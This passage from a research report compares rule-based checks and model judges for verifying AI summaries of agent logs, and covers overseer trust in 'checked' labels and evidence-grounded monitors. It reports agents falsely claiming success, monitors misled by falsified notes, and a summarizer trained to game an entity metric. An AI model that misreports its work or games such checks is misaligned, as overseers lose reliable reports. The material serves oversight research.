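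| Swapped relation (14 and 187 reversed) | Miss it, unless they compare whole records | Catches some | Rules: how they work. Judge: measured on conversations |
| False outcome ("Restore test passed") | Miss it, unless the log has a field for the result | Ranges from little better than guessing to about 80% caught | Rules: how they work. Judge: measured on customer service and robot tasks |
| Lost negation ("approved" for "not approved") | Miss it | Catches most in single sentences | Rules: how they work. Judge: measured on radiology reports |

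Most of the conclusions about rules need no experiment because they follow from how a lookup works. The conclusions about model judges depend on measurements, none of which come from summaries of agent logs.

Results conflict on how well model judges detect wrong numbers. In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini detected 93% of 130 reasoning steps in which only a number had been changed. On the conversation summaries in *DIAL-SUMMER*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did little better than chance on a category that included wrong numbers. An altered number in a calculation often contradicts the steps before it. In a summary of a log, 41 deletions are as plausible as 14, so a judge has to find the right line in the log to notice the error.

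Judges seem to handle negation well, at least in short texts. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested the model Jev on single sentences with planted errors, such as "no left pleural effusion" where the patient had one. Jev caught 92% of the false negations. It was also very good at distinguishing correct sentences from those with a changed location, such as "right" for "left". Dropping a "not" from a summary is the opposite error, and it is probably about as easy to spot if the judge is looking at the right line of the log.

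A summary can omit an entity without getting a lower score from a model judge. In an example from Katwe and colleagues, MiniCheck gives a perfect score to a summary that reports a bank's revenue but leaves out the $1.5 billion it set aside for bad loans.

Rules can partly check relations. The relation score in the Composite Hallucination Index breaks sentences into a subject, a verb and an object, and looks for a matching triple in the source. Across the 16 summarization systems in SummEval, this score had a higher correlation with human consistency ratings (0.51) than any other measure in the comparison, including MiniCheck (0.35) and the index's own entity score (0.15). With only 16 systems, this ranking is weak evidence.

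The relation score would still pass the swapped sentence about the backups. The sentence's two triples, "agent, deleted, 14 objects" and "agent, deleted, 187 objects", are both in the log, and a triple has no place for the bucket. A program that compares whole records, with the bucket and the count in the same row, would catch the swap, but it needs the summary as fields.

### Matching names and false relations

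Another weakness of the relation score is that it accepts two triples as a match if their *embeddings* are similar enough. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts about similar things get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings takes little compute and can match reworded text, so it looks like a good compromise between exact lookup and a full judge.

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) shows how badly embedding similarity can fail. It tested 8,327 original texts, each paired with a faithful but longer rewording and a near-copy containing one false fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". An ordinary embedding model placed the false copy closer to the original in 99.6% of cases. The average similarity, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.99 for the false copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewordings. Katwe and colleagues accept a match at 0.85. They use a different embedding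 model and much shorter pieces of text, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but replacing "stg" with "prd" is the same kind of small change.

Adeola then trained the model to prefer the faithful version, and it did so in 29% of cases. The training caused a new problem, which Adeola calls "entity overpowering". One summary of an article about Liverpool football club contained the right names (Steven Gerrard, Brendan Rodgers, Raheem Sterling, Anfield) but made false claims about Sterling and drug use. Human experts gave it 2 out of 5 for consistency. The original model rated its similarity to the article at 0.41, but the trained model rated it at 0.89, apparently because the matching names outweighed the false claims.

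The trained model did better on a second example. The summary said the footballer Filipe Luis doubted that he was a player for Atletico Madrid, but the article reported that he wanted to stay at Chelsea. The original model gave the summary a similarity of 0.87, and the trained model lowered it to 0.64. Adeola chose both examples from summaries on which the two models disagreed strongly, so they don't show how often either result occurs. Across all 1,600 SummEval summaries, though, the trained model's similarity had almost no correlation with the experts' consistency ratings (0.02, against 0.21 for the original), partly because the trained model penalized summaries for leaving things out. Neither model is good enough to check a summary for an overseer.

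### False outcomes

Agents often report success after failing, so a log may already contain a false outcome before anyone summarizes it. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled a robot. Claude Code claimed success on 82% of the tasks it failed, and Codex on 71%. A fresh judge, shown the final images that the agents had already received, recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, so most of the errors were visible in those images. These figures cover only false claims and don't measure how often the judge would have doubted a true one.

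Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, got much worse results from judges that read the transcripts of customer-service agents. Some agents told customers that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Five judges, each with five prompts, had to tell such runs from successful ones. None scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges rated a run as about 0.3 points more complete, out of 1, if the agent used confident phrases such as "successfully". These judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

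A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, and took about a millisecond per run. It learned from labelled examples which wording tends to accompany failure, so a company would have to retrain it for its own agents. It doesn't check the claim against anything. Advani recommends using such classifiers to decide which runs to examine first.

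If the log or the system records the result, a program can read it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the state of the application agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a judge using the agent's trace and screenshots agreed on 95. Much of the difference came from the evidence available to each, because the decisive line was sometimes in a part of the terminal that no screenshot showed. For the backup log, a program could read the restore test's exit code, a number that most command-line programs return to signal success or failure.

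### Rules and judges on the same material

Only a few studies have given rules and a model the same material and compared both with a known answer. None used summaries of agent logs.

*SummaC* (2021), which introduced the entailment classifier of that name, makes the most relevant comparison. It tested the classifier against a program that flagged any person, place or organisation in a summary that was missing from the source. Across six collections of news summaries, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 74% and the program's 57%. On XSumFaith, where summaries often contain invented content, the program reached 63% and beat every method except the best classifier, which reached 66%. A name lookup therefore does well only when the errors are invented names.

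In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner compared an entailment model with a hand-written script on descriptions of restaurants. They turned each fact about a restaurant into a sentence and used the model to check entailment in both directions. They counted a fact as omitted if the description didn't entail it, and counted the description as adding something if the facts together didn't entail it. The script did better than the model, slightly on text from automatic systems and clearly on text by people. On a larger set, they examined 100 cases where the two disagreed and judged that the model was right in 45. The script had missed additions such as "with full service", while the model didn't accept "cheap" for a price under £20.

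Advani compared regular expressions with GPT-5 at sorting the final messages of failed runs into false claims of success and honest admissions of failure. The regular expressions agreed with a person more often than GPT-5 did, but the sample favoured them because it included only messages they had classified clearly, leaving out the 21% of failures they couldn't place.

In the newest comparison, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs by agents working with electronic health records and planted one error in each of 416 copies. In some copies, the agent never placed an order but reported it as done. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of six open models caught 87%, and together they caught 97%.

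| Material | Measure | Rules | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Balanced accuracy | 57% | 74% |
| Restaurant descriptions by automatic systems | Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Restaurant descriptions by people | Accuracy | 88.5% | 70.0% |
| Final messages of failed customer-service runs | Agreement with a person | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Completed computer tasks | Agreement with people | 94% | 79% |
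| Clinical runs with planted errors | Errors caught | 71% | 87% |

Rules did better where someone had tailored them to a narrow subject or they could read the exact state of a system. Models did better on news summaries and on the planted clinical errors, which were more varied. The entailment models in the first three rows are from 2020 and 2021, and current models would probably do much better there.

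#### Agents' claims about their own work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used rules and then a model to match coding agents' final messages to the logs. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first log entry that contained the same string. For a claim such as "I did not modify the config", the program accepted the claim if no entry touched the file. The rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and the model settled 52.8%, which the rules couldn't settle.

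To test the model, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 of the claims it had decided. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log didn't support and rejected 7 of the 36 that the log did support. It agreed with the hand coding on 56% of the claims, which gives a kappa of 0.185, little better than chance. The model marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but the true share is probably higher because it wrongly accepted the agents' claims more often than it wrongly rejected them. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

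The hand coding didn't test the rules, which can also pass false claims. If an agent claims to have run test_login.py but only opened it, a search for the file name finds an entry and the claim passes, even though the entry shows only that the agent touched the file.

#### An investment firm's audit

*What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by researchers at the investment firm RA Capital of 300 short company descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4 had written from structured data. A program applied six rules, and GPT-5 judged 299 of the descriptions. All 6,252 numbers in the descriptions matched the data. But 79 descriptions broke a rule against mentioning any category that wasn't a field in the data. GPT-5 flagged only 14 of those 79, and none of the other 220.

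The program was right under the rule's wording, and GPT-5's own instructions also listed such categories as a violation. However, all 79 failures came from the word "regulatory" in the phrase "scientific and regulatory event data is unavailable". The firm's scientific data include records from the US drug regulator, so the word describes them fairly and would hardly mislead an investor. Passing all 79 would have been easy to defend, but GPT-5 was inconsistent, flagging the word 14 times and passing it 65 times.

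Neither failure rate is a good guide to the quality of the descriptions. The program reached 26% by repeatedly flagging one harmless word, and GPT-5 reached 4.7% by interpreting the same word inconsistently. Nobody read the descriptions for meaning, so the audit doesn't show whether the other 220 were sound.

### A combined procedure

Some systems use rules for some checks and models for others. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes one for medical-device documents that compares dates, numbers and identifiers by pattern matching and uses neural methods for complex statements. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that handle everyday tasks, a program checks facts such as whether the agent sent exactly one reply in an email thread, and a model judge checks whether the reply asks for the right thing. The judges' majority verdicts agreed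 with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of sampled cases, depending on the type of check. The reviewers could see each verdict and its explanation, which may have influenced them.

A similar procedure for summaries of agent logs could have five steps:

1. A program looks up every name and number in the summary, matching each type by its own rule, and collects the log lines where it finds them. It flags whatever it can't find.
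2. The program compares whole records, such as the bucket and count of each deletion or the exit code of each test, with the same fields in the summary.
3. A judge reads each remaining sentence with the relevant log lines and checks who did what, to which target, and how it ended.
4. The program goes through a list of critical facts drawn from the log alone. If a fact has no exact match in the summary, the judge answers a separate question about whether it is there.
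5. If any step raises an objection to something critical, or the program and the judge disagree about it, a person sees the sentence next to the log lines.

On the original backup summary, the first step flags stg-backups-us, and the second shows that the 14 deletions belong to prd-backups-eu. If the log has an exit code for the restore test, the second step also catches the false "passed". Otherwise, the judge has to catch it. The fourth step shows that the summary omits the production bucket and the key file. The sentence with the swapped counts passes the first step but fails the second.

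Step 5 matters because the study of agents' claims let its model decide everything the rules couldn't settle. An overseer can be stricter by requiring the judge to quote the log line that proves any outcome it accepts. A program can then check that the line exists and records the result of a command, which would rule out "All tests pass" in the agent's own message.

The evidence a judge reads also makes a large difference. Ghafouri gave the same six models different amounts of evidence and compared how often they flagged the faulty runs with how often they flagged the sound originals. The last two columns give the difference between these rates in percentage points, for judges told to examine each step.

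| What the judges saw | Sound runs flagged | Extra faulty runs flagged, same final answer | Extra faulty runs flagged, changed final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
| The agent's commands as well | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| The system's responses as well | 7% | 81 | 68 |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 6% | 81 | 59 |

When the judges couldn't see the commands and responses, they flagged half of the sound runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help, and it made the judges 18 points worse at noticing values the agent had misreported. Advani's judges were similarly swayed by confident language. A judge of summaries should therefore see the commands and responses, and the software should leave out the agent's commentary or label it as the agent's claim.

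A company could instead blend the results into a single score. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) trained a small model to weigh simple text measures and a language model's ratings together. The blended score tracked human judgments better than any single measure in every area they tested. But like any average, it can hide one serious objection from an overseer, and it doesn't show where to look.

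### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose the rules and the judge make their mistakes independently, and a summary gets a flag if either objects. A flawed summary escapes only if both miss it, so the miss rates multiply:

combined miss rate = rules' miss rate × judge's miss rate

A sound summary escapes a flag only if both pass it, so false alarms accumulate:

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − rules' rate) × (1 − judge's rate)

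In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 summaries are flawed. The rules miss 40% of the flawed summaries and flag 5% of the sound ones. The judge misses 30% of the flawed summaries and flags 8% of the sound ones.

| A summary gets a flag if | Flawed caught | Sound flagged | Logs to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules object | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| The judge objects | 70 | 72 | 142 |
| Either objects | 88 | 113 | 201 |
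| Both object | 42 | 4 | 46 |

Flagging a summary when either the rules or the judge finds a problem catches 18 more flawed summaries than the judge alone, but also raises 41 more false alarms. Flagging only when both find a problem saves overseers most of the reading but misses more than half of the flawed summaries. That would be a poor policy for critical facts, because many types of error can be detected by only one of the two checks.

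Ghafouri's results are close to what we would expect if the two methods missed errors independently. Their miss rates of 29% and 13% multiply to just under 4%, and the combination missed 3%. But the test couldn't fully measure false alarms, because a run counted as sound only if it had passed the rule-based checker, which therefore couldn't raise any. Ghafouri also designed both the checker and the planted errors, and several of the checker's rules, such as those on patient identity and dosing, cover the same kinds of error.

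#### Shared blind spots

Now suppose that 25 of the 100 flawed summaries contain an error that neither check can detect. The rules still miss 40 summaries and the judge still misses 30, but both miss those 25. Among the other 75, the rules miss 15 and the judge misses 5, so by chance they would both miss about one. The combination misses 26 instead of 12. Adding the rules to the judge catches only four more flawed summaries, while false alarms still rise from 72 to 113.

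Such blind spots are easy to create. A search can match an agent's false "All tests pass" in the log, and a careless judge can believe it. If a model leaves the key file off the list of critical facts, neither the program nor the judge will look for it in step 4. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports a case in which four models extracted loan conditions from company filings. In 220 filings, none of the four recorded a financial threshold, but a closer reading found that 16 of those filings contained one. All 16 omissions came from one rule in the models' shared software, so using four models gave no protection.

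Agreement between a rule and a judge can also look more reassuring than it is. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports that a score based on matching keywords and entities ranked 21 systems much as a judge's faithfulness ratings did (a correlation of 0.91). But language models had written the reference notes used for matching, and the judge was also a model. The paper warns that agreement may be weaker on single notes, which matters because overseers have to decide about single summaries.

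Measuring how much two checks overlap requires running both on summaries with known errors and counting the errors that both miss. Each type of error should be counted separately. A plain lookup misses every false outcome that contains no name, so for that type the combined miss rate equals the judge's.

### Cost and repeatability

Simple lookups take almost no computing time. On one graphics card, the name lookup in *SummaC* processed 55,900 news articles a minute, about 130 times as many as the entailment classifier. More elaborate rules lose much of this advantage. The Composite Hallucination Index takes 4.3 seconds per article on an ordinary processor, compared with 7.6 seconds for MiniCheck, because it uses small models to parse sentences and compare relations. The larger burden of using rules is the time people spend writing them.

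The cost of using a model judge depends mostly on how much of the log it reads. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, reading the 13 million tokens of the research run in *Transect* would cost $13. Reading them again for each of 20 sentences in a summary would cost $260. If a program first finds the relevant lines and passes on 2,000 tokens per sentence, the 20 judgments would cost four cents. This saving is a good reason to run the rules first, though the judge then can't notice anything in the lines the program left out.

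An investigator can reproduce a rule's verdict months later, but a model judge's verdict may have changed by then. The audit at RA Capital shows that a judge's verdict can also vary between nearly identical texts. But a rule also repeats its mistakes. The code in *MultiVerse* wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts until the researchers corrected it. Once somebody finds such a mistake, they can fix it for every future case, which is much harder to guarantee by rewording a judge's prompt.

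### Incomplete source records

All of these checks compare the summary with the log, so none of them can detect something that the log doesn't contain. If the logging software failed to record that the agent read /home/deploy/prod.key, a summary that omits the file is still faithful to the log. Neither the lookup nor the judge can flag the omission, and a list of critical facts drawn from the log can't include the file. Ghafouri makes the general point that if an error leaves everything a judge sees unchanged, the judge can't do better than chance at telling the faulty run from the sound one.

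A log can also be complete but wrong. The simulated hospital system in Ghafouri's experiment acknowledges every order without saving it. The log therefore contains a confirmation for each order, and a summary that lists the orders as placed would pass every check even though the patient's record never changed.

Before anyone writes a summary, a program can look for some gaps, such as missing sequence numbers, long silences or a sub-agent that started but left no log of its own. Similarly, the system for medical-device documents stops before the language model writes anything if critical information is missing from its input, and continues with a warning if the gaps are minor. A company can also compare the agent's log with records that the agent doesn't control, such as the storage provider's list of deletions.

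*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compares a language-model reviewer with a plain registry lookup when the registry is intact, when half of its entries are removed, and when it contains 10% spurious entries. A company could use a similar design to test how its oversight checks behave when the record is damaged. It could delete or add lines in a copy of a log, then see which check still flags a problem.

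## What happens after a check, and how far overseers can rely on it

Suppose a check flags the backup summary for omitting prd-backups-eu and /home/deploy/prod.key. The software could then withhold the summary, have the model write a new one, add the missing names, or show the overseer the relevant log lines. Each response has a drawback, and some can replace an error the check detected with one it can't detect.

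### Four responses to a flag

Withholding every flagged summary makes sense only if most flags are right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags that an automatic verifier raised on answers about heart disease. It found that 284 (47%) were real hallucinations and 235 (39%) were verifier mistakes. The rest came from differences between sources or guideline versions. In two-thirds of the confirmed cases, the answer had a wrong numeric threshold or changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Someone could correct a line like that and keep the rest of the answer. Withholding an agent summary is worse than correcting it, because the overseer then has to read the log or decide without the summary.

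Regenerating the summary saves the overseer's time, but the new version can contain a worse error. A model told that it left out prd-backups-eu might falsely write "Backups in prd-backups-eu were unaffected," and key-entity recall would rise because the name is now present. The model may also change sentences that were correct. In a pilot reported in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a model that looked for security flaws in code reconsidered its verdicts in light of listed concerns. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes wrongly flagged repaired code as flawed. The software therefore has to run every check again on the new summary, including the comparison of whole records.

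Regenerating until a summary passes is riskier still. Suppose a log is so confusing that 90% of drafts are flawed. Suppose also that the checks catch 70% of flawed drafts and wrongly flag 8% of sound ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 270 flawed and 92 sound ones would pass, so about three-quarters of the summaries that reached an overseer would be flawed, and none would carry a flag. The software should limit the number of attempts and tell the overseer how many drafts failed, since repeated failures suggest the log is hard to summarize.

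Appending the missing names to a summary takes almost no work and leaves its other sentences unchanged. But a line such as "Also in the log: prd-backups-eu, /home/deploy/prod.key" raises recall to 100% without telling the overseer that the agent deleted anything from the bucket. A program can avoid this by appending the log entry itself, which includes the action and its target.

Showing the overseer the source passage adds reading time but no new model-written text. One participant in *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of company chatbots, distrusted AI summaries and preferred a system that "points me to exactly the file that would answer my question." Participants also said they got too little help after opening a file, so software that links to a 56,000-line log should open it at the right line and highlight that line.

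| Response | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the summary | The overseer reads the log or waits | False flags block sound summaries |
| Regenerate it | Another model call and a full set of checks | The missing name appears in a false sentence |
| Append the missing names | Almost none | The overseer sees a name without its outcome |
| Show the source passage | A few minutes of reading | The passage lacks context, or the overseer misreads it |

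For anything critical, the source passage is the best of the four. Appending the log entry is probably enough for routine omissions.

### How people review agents' work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in agents' work. Each study tested 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web and ran code through Magentic-UI, an interface that lists the agent's steps, summarizes groups of steps and shows screenshots.

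In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent had put three items in the basket according to the log, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

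The second study compared three condensed views of finished runs, which the researchers made by hand. Participants could still open the full log.

| View | Content | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps as a diagram | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
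| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each view came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. But participants' explanations suggest another cause. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart draws the most attention to the process. A summary that describes an agent's work step by step may also lead overseers to accept wrong answers.

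For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist and the assumptions into the full log, with links between them. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. They judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface (37 of 48) and 73% with the original (35 of 48). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants who caught an error were faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

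The new interface also made participants more confident when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82, while their confidence in the correct answers they accepted fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.71. A manager could have used low confidence to choose which approvals to review again under the old interface, but under the new one confidence no longer separated good approvals from bad ones. Participants missed only 11 errors with each interface, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

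The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed. The interface showed one next to every requirement recorded as met in the agent's log, even when the log was wrong.

### The effect of a "checked" label

Like those check marks, a label saying that software has checked a summary could make overseers less careful. The closest test is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency. In the study, 162 people judged AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had retrieved, and the third saw an explanation from an AI. The third group was told in the instructions that "a different AI will check the answer".

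| What participants saw | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Another AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy doesn't show most of the problem. It was 86% with the full article and still 81% with the AI check, because people who saw the check accepted nearly all the correct answers, which made up for many of the errors they missed. They trusted the supporting information no more than the other groups did, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more.

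This was a harsh test of a label, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the checking model to justify every answer, whether it was right or wrong. A better checker would mislead people less often. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake. Still, the result shows how people may respond when a check passes a bad summary, as every check described so far sometimes does.

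*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar difference between showing people verdicts and showing them evidence. An AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences, and people took over the 280 it was least confident about. They relied on the AI too much when they saw its label, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. The combined accuracy of people and AI was 91.3% with evidence alone and 89.3% when people had no help, while the AI alone scored 87.7%. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm. Overseers who read summaries every day are also practised, so a company would have to test its labels on experienced staff.

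A "verified" label also carries little information if the checker gives it too freely. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), an automatic checker was right about 44 of 45 sound claims in data-driven articles, but it identified only 12 of 29 misleading ones and marked most of the others as verified. An "unsure" label can also mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people believed false headlines more often when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them.

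People's stated scepticism doesn't reliably show how much AI summaries influence them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) ranked AI summaries below user reviews, but the summaries influenced them about twice as often as those rankings implied. Compulsory review steps also have limits. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who tried a research tool with mandatory checkpoints reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked.

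AI overseers have a similar weakness. In their main study, Liu and Gao gave 11 model configurations code to inspect, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate call and showing the model which ones were false recovered 12 points for one model, but a second model gained less, possibly by chance. An AI monitor that receives a summary marked "checked" may likewise accept the mark without opening the log.

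A label that states what the check covered, such as "All five names are in the log. Outcomes not checked," would probably be safer than "checked." Nobody seems to have tested such a label on overseers. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of teaching materials that experts had approved, warns that a label can keep its influence after the checking behind it has become cursory. It recommends recording who checked what, and when. Overseers should also open some logs whose summaries passed, as Anthropic's reviewers read random interactions alongside the cited ones.

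### Monitors that go back to the evidence

An AI monitor can search the original material, rather than a summary, for decisions that a person should review. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, which benchmarks such monitors on three tests of 100 cases each.

- **Missing constraints.** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents that describe software projects. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document no longer mentions, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
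- **Silent substitutions.** They made five changes to each project that contradict its document but pass all its existing tests. One example replaces exact matching with a looser comparison, which changes the meaning of a score.
- **Real sessions.** The monitor reads a coding session up to the point where the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision that the user objected to.

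The same paper proposes the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which arranges the material for the monitor. A program groups pieces of code into conditions, operations and results, and pieces of a log into requests, actions and responses. It then links related groups and records the location of every piece. The program doesn't call a model, so it can't introduce a model's mistakes, and the monitor still reads the original text. The table gives the scores for two of the eight models, with 1 being a perfect score.

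| Test and measure | GPT-5.6 Sol, original material | GPT-5.6 Sol, graph | Kimi K3, original material | Kimi K3, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints identified | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Substitutions understood | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Substituted code located | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Disputed decision identified | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Evidence for the decision found | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

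The graph helped the models find the right place more than it helped them interpret what was there. On missing constraints and silent substitutions, both models did worse with RepoGraph, an earlier way of organizing code, than with the original material.

False alarms remained a problem for some monitors. In a separate test on real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna without the graph flagged 90% of the cases that needed a user's attention, but also 88% of those that didn't. With the graph, it flagged 94% and 84%. GLM-5.3 improved more with the graph. Its false alarms fell from 36% to 16%, and the share of cases it correctly flagged rose from 46% to 54%, but it still missed almost half of the cases that needed attention.

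The most useful part for anyone planning to send overseers to the source is the analysis of failures by three monitors that used the graph. The monitors already had the evidence they needed in 69% to 81% of their failures in the tests on missing constraints and silent substitutions, and in every failure in the real sessions. A better search could not have prevented these failures, but a clearer arrangement of the evidence might have.

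The paper also describes five research tasks that OpenAI's Codex did with and without a review routine built on the graph. In one, Codex had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed, and without the review Codex reported success. With the review, it found that the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. A summary reading "API checks passed" would have matched the log but still been misleading. Codex ran each task only once each way, so the cases illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works.

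### Summaries with links to their source

A summarizer can also link its text to the source as it writes. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tests a method called SymGen on basketball reports and other texts. In place of a value such as a score, the model writes the name of the field that contains it, and a program fills in the value. A reader who points at the number sees where it came from.

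For 20 basketball games, more than 99% of the links pointed to the correct field. A program that added links afterwards by searching for matching values got only 35% to 46% right, because the same number often appears in several fields. This is a strong reason to record sources while writing the summary of an agent log full of small counts.

To test whether links help people, the researchers asked 60 annotators to judge four reports each, two with links and two without. Some reports contained one wrong number, within two units of the correct one. With links, annotators decided 20% faster, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at finding errors. In the third Magentic-UI study, a more convenient interface also saved time and raised confidence without improving detection. The time saved is still useful if overseers use it to open more logs.

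If the backup summary took its bucket names from the fields of the deletion records, it could not contain stg-backups-us. But Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn that the words around a correct reference can still be false. For example, the sentence "Backups in prd-backups-eu were unaffected" could be false even if the bucket's name is linked correctly. Links also don't help if the summary never mentions the key file.

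The links in the Transect package serve the same purpose for much longer logs, such as the one from the 13-million-token research run. Pilditch and colleagues had a model label the main agent's 580 outputs from that run by research activity, and it labeled only two as forming hypotheses. A reviewer can follow the links to those two outputs and see that the agent was planning theoretical work on a method it had already proposed. But the reviewer would have to read the other 578 outputs to find out whether the model overlooked any hypotheses.

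A link can also lead to a true record that is weaker evidence than it seems. The package traced one sub-agent that opened a review of the draft paper, with instructions to fix nine problems. In all five of its runs, the model labeled this as responding to the review. But the record shows only that the sub-agent opened the file, and a reviewer would need to read the later edits to learn whether it fixed anything. Pilditch and colleagues present the run as a descriptive case study and haven't tested whether reviewers who use Transect find more problems.

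### Training a summarizer on the check

A company whose summaries keep failing a check may be tempted to train the summarizer to pass it. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, did this with Flan-T5-Large, a small older model, on transcripts of meetings. The model wrote summaries, a program scored their entities, and the training made high-scoring summaries more likely. The score was an earlier relative of their Composite Hallucination Index:

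EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

PH measures correct entities that the summary adds, and EF measures entities taken accurately from the source. The other three terms lower the score. NH measures invented entities, OF measures too much focus on a few entities, and LF measures important entities that the summary omits.

Before training, scores ranged from 0 to about 0.55. Afterwards, they mostly stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. The F1 score for overlap between the summaries' entities and those in human-written summaries also rose, from mostly below 0.5 to often between 0.6 and 1.0. In one example, the untrained model described a new deal between IBM and Oracle, although the transcript never mentioned IBM. The trained model described an existing agreement with Oracle and Microsoft, and the score rose from 0.12 to 0.52.

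The exact scores are hard to interpret. According to the paper, a summary with no errors scores 1, but e^0 is 1, so each of the three error terms still adds 1 to the denominator. If every term lies between 0 and 1, an error-free summary that takes all its entities from the source scores 0.55, and no summary can score below about 0.2. The paper reports scores of 0 and 0.12, which suggests that the software calculates something different from the published formula.

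More generally, the index gives credit for names even when the summary's claims about them are wrong. The trained model's sentence would get the same score if it said that the speaker had cancelled the agreement with Oracle and Microsoft. Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that the index needs a separate check on relations. They also report that the trained model sometimes copied entities at the expense of good paraphrasing.

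A summarizer trained on source precision and key-entity recall could learn to describe the backup run like this: "The run involved stg-backups-eu, prd-backups-eu, /home/deploy/prod.key, ops@example.com and counts of 187 and 14." Both scores would be 100%, compared with 80% and 67% for the original summary. The overseer would learn that the run involved the key file and the production bucket, which is an improvement, but not that the agent had read the key file and deleted files from the bucket. The sentence also omits the restore test. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever raises the score, and a list of names is easier to produce than a correct account of the run.

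A reward based on whole records would be harder to exploit, because the summary would have to connect prd-backups-eu with the deletion of 14 objects. The company should also keep at least one check out of training, along with a set of summaries that people compare with the logs by hand. If more summaries pass the check used in training but people still find as many errors in the hand comparison, the model has learned to satisfy the check without becoming more accurate. Choosing prompts by their score on a check, or regenerating summaries until they pass, can cause the same problem without any training, though more slowly.
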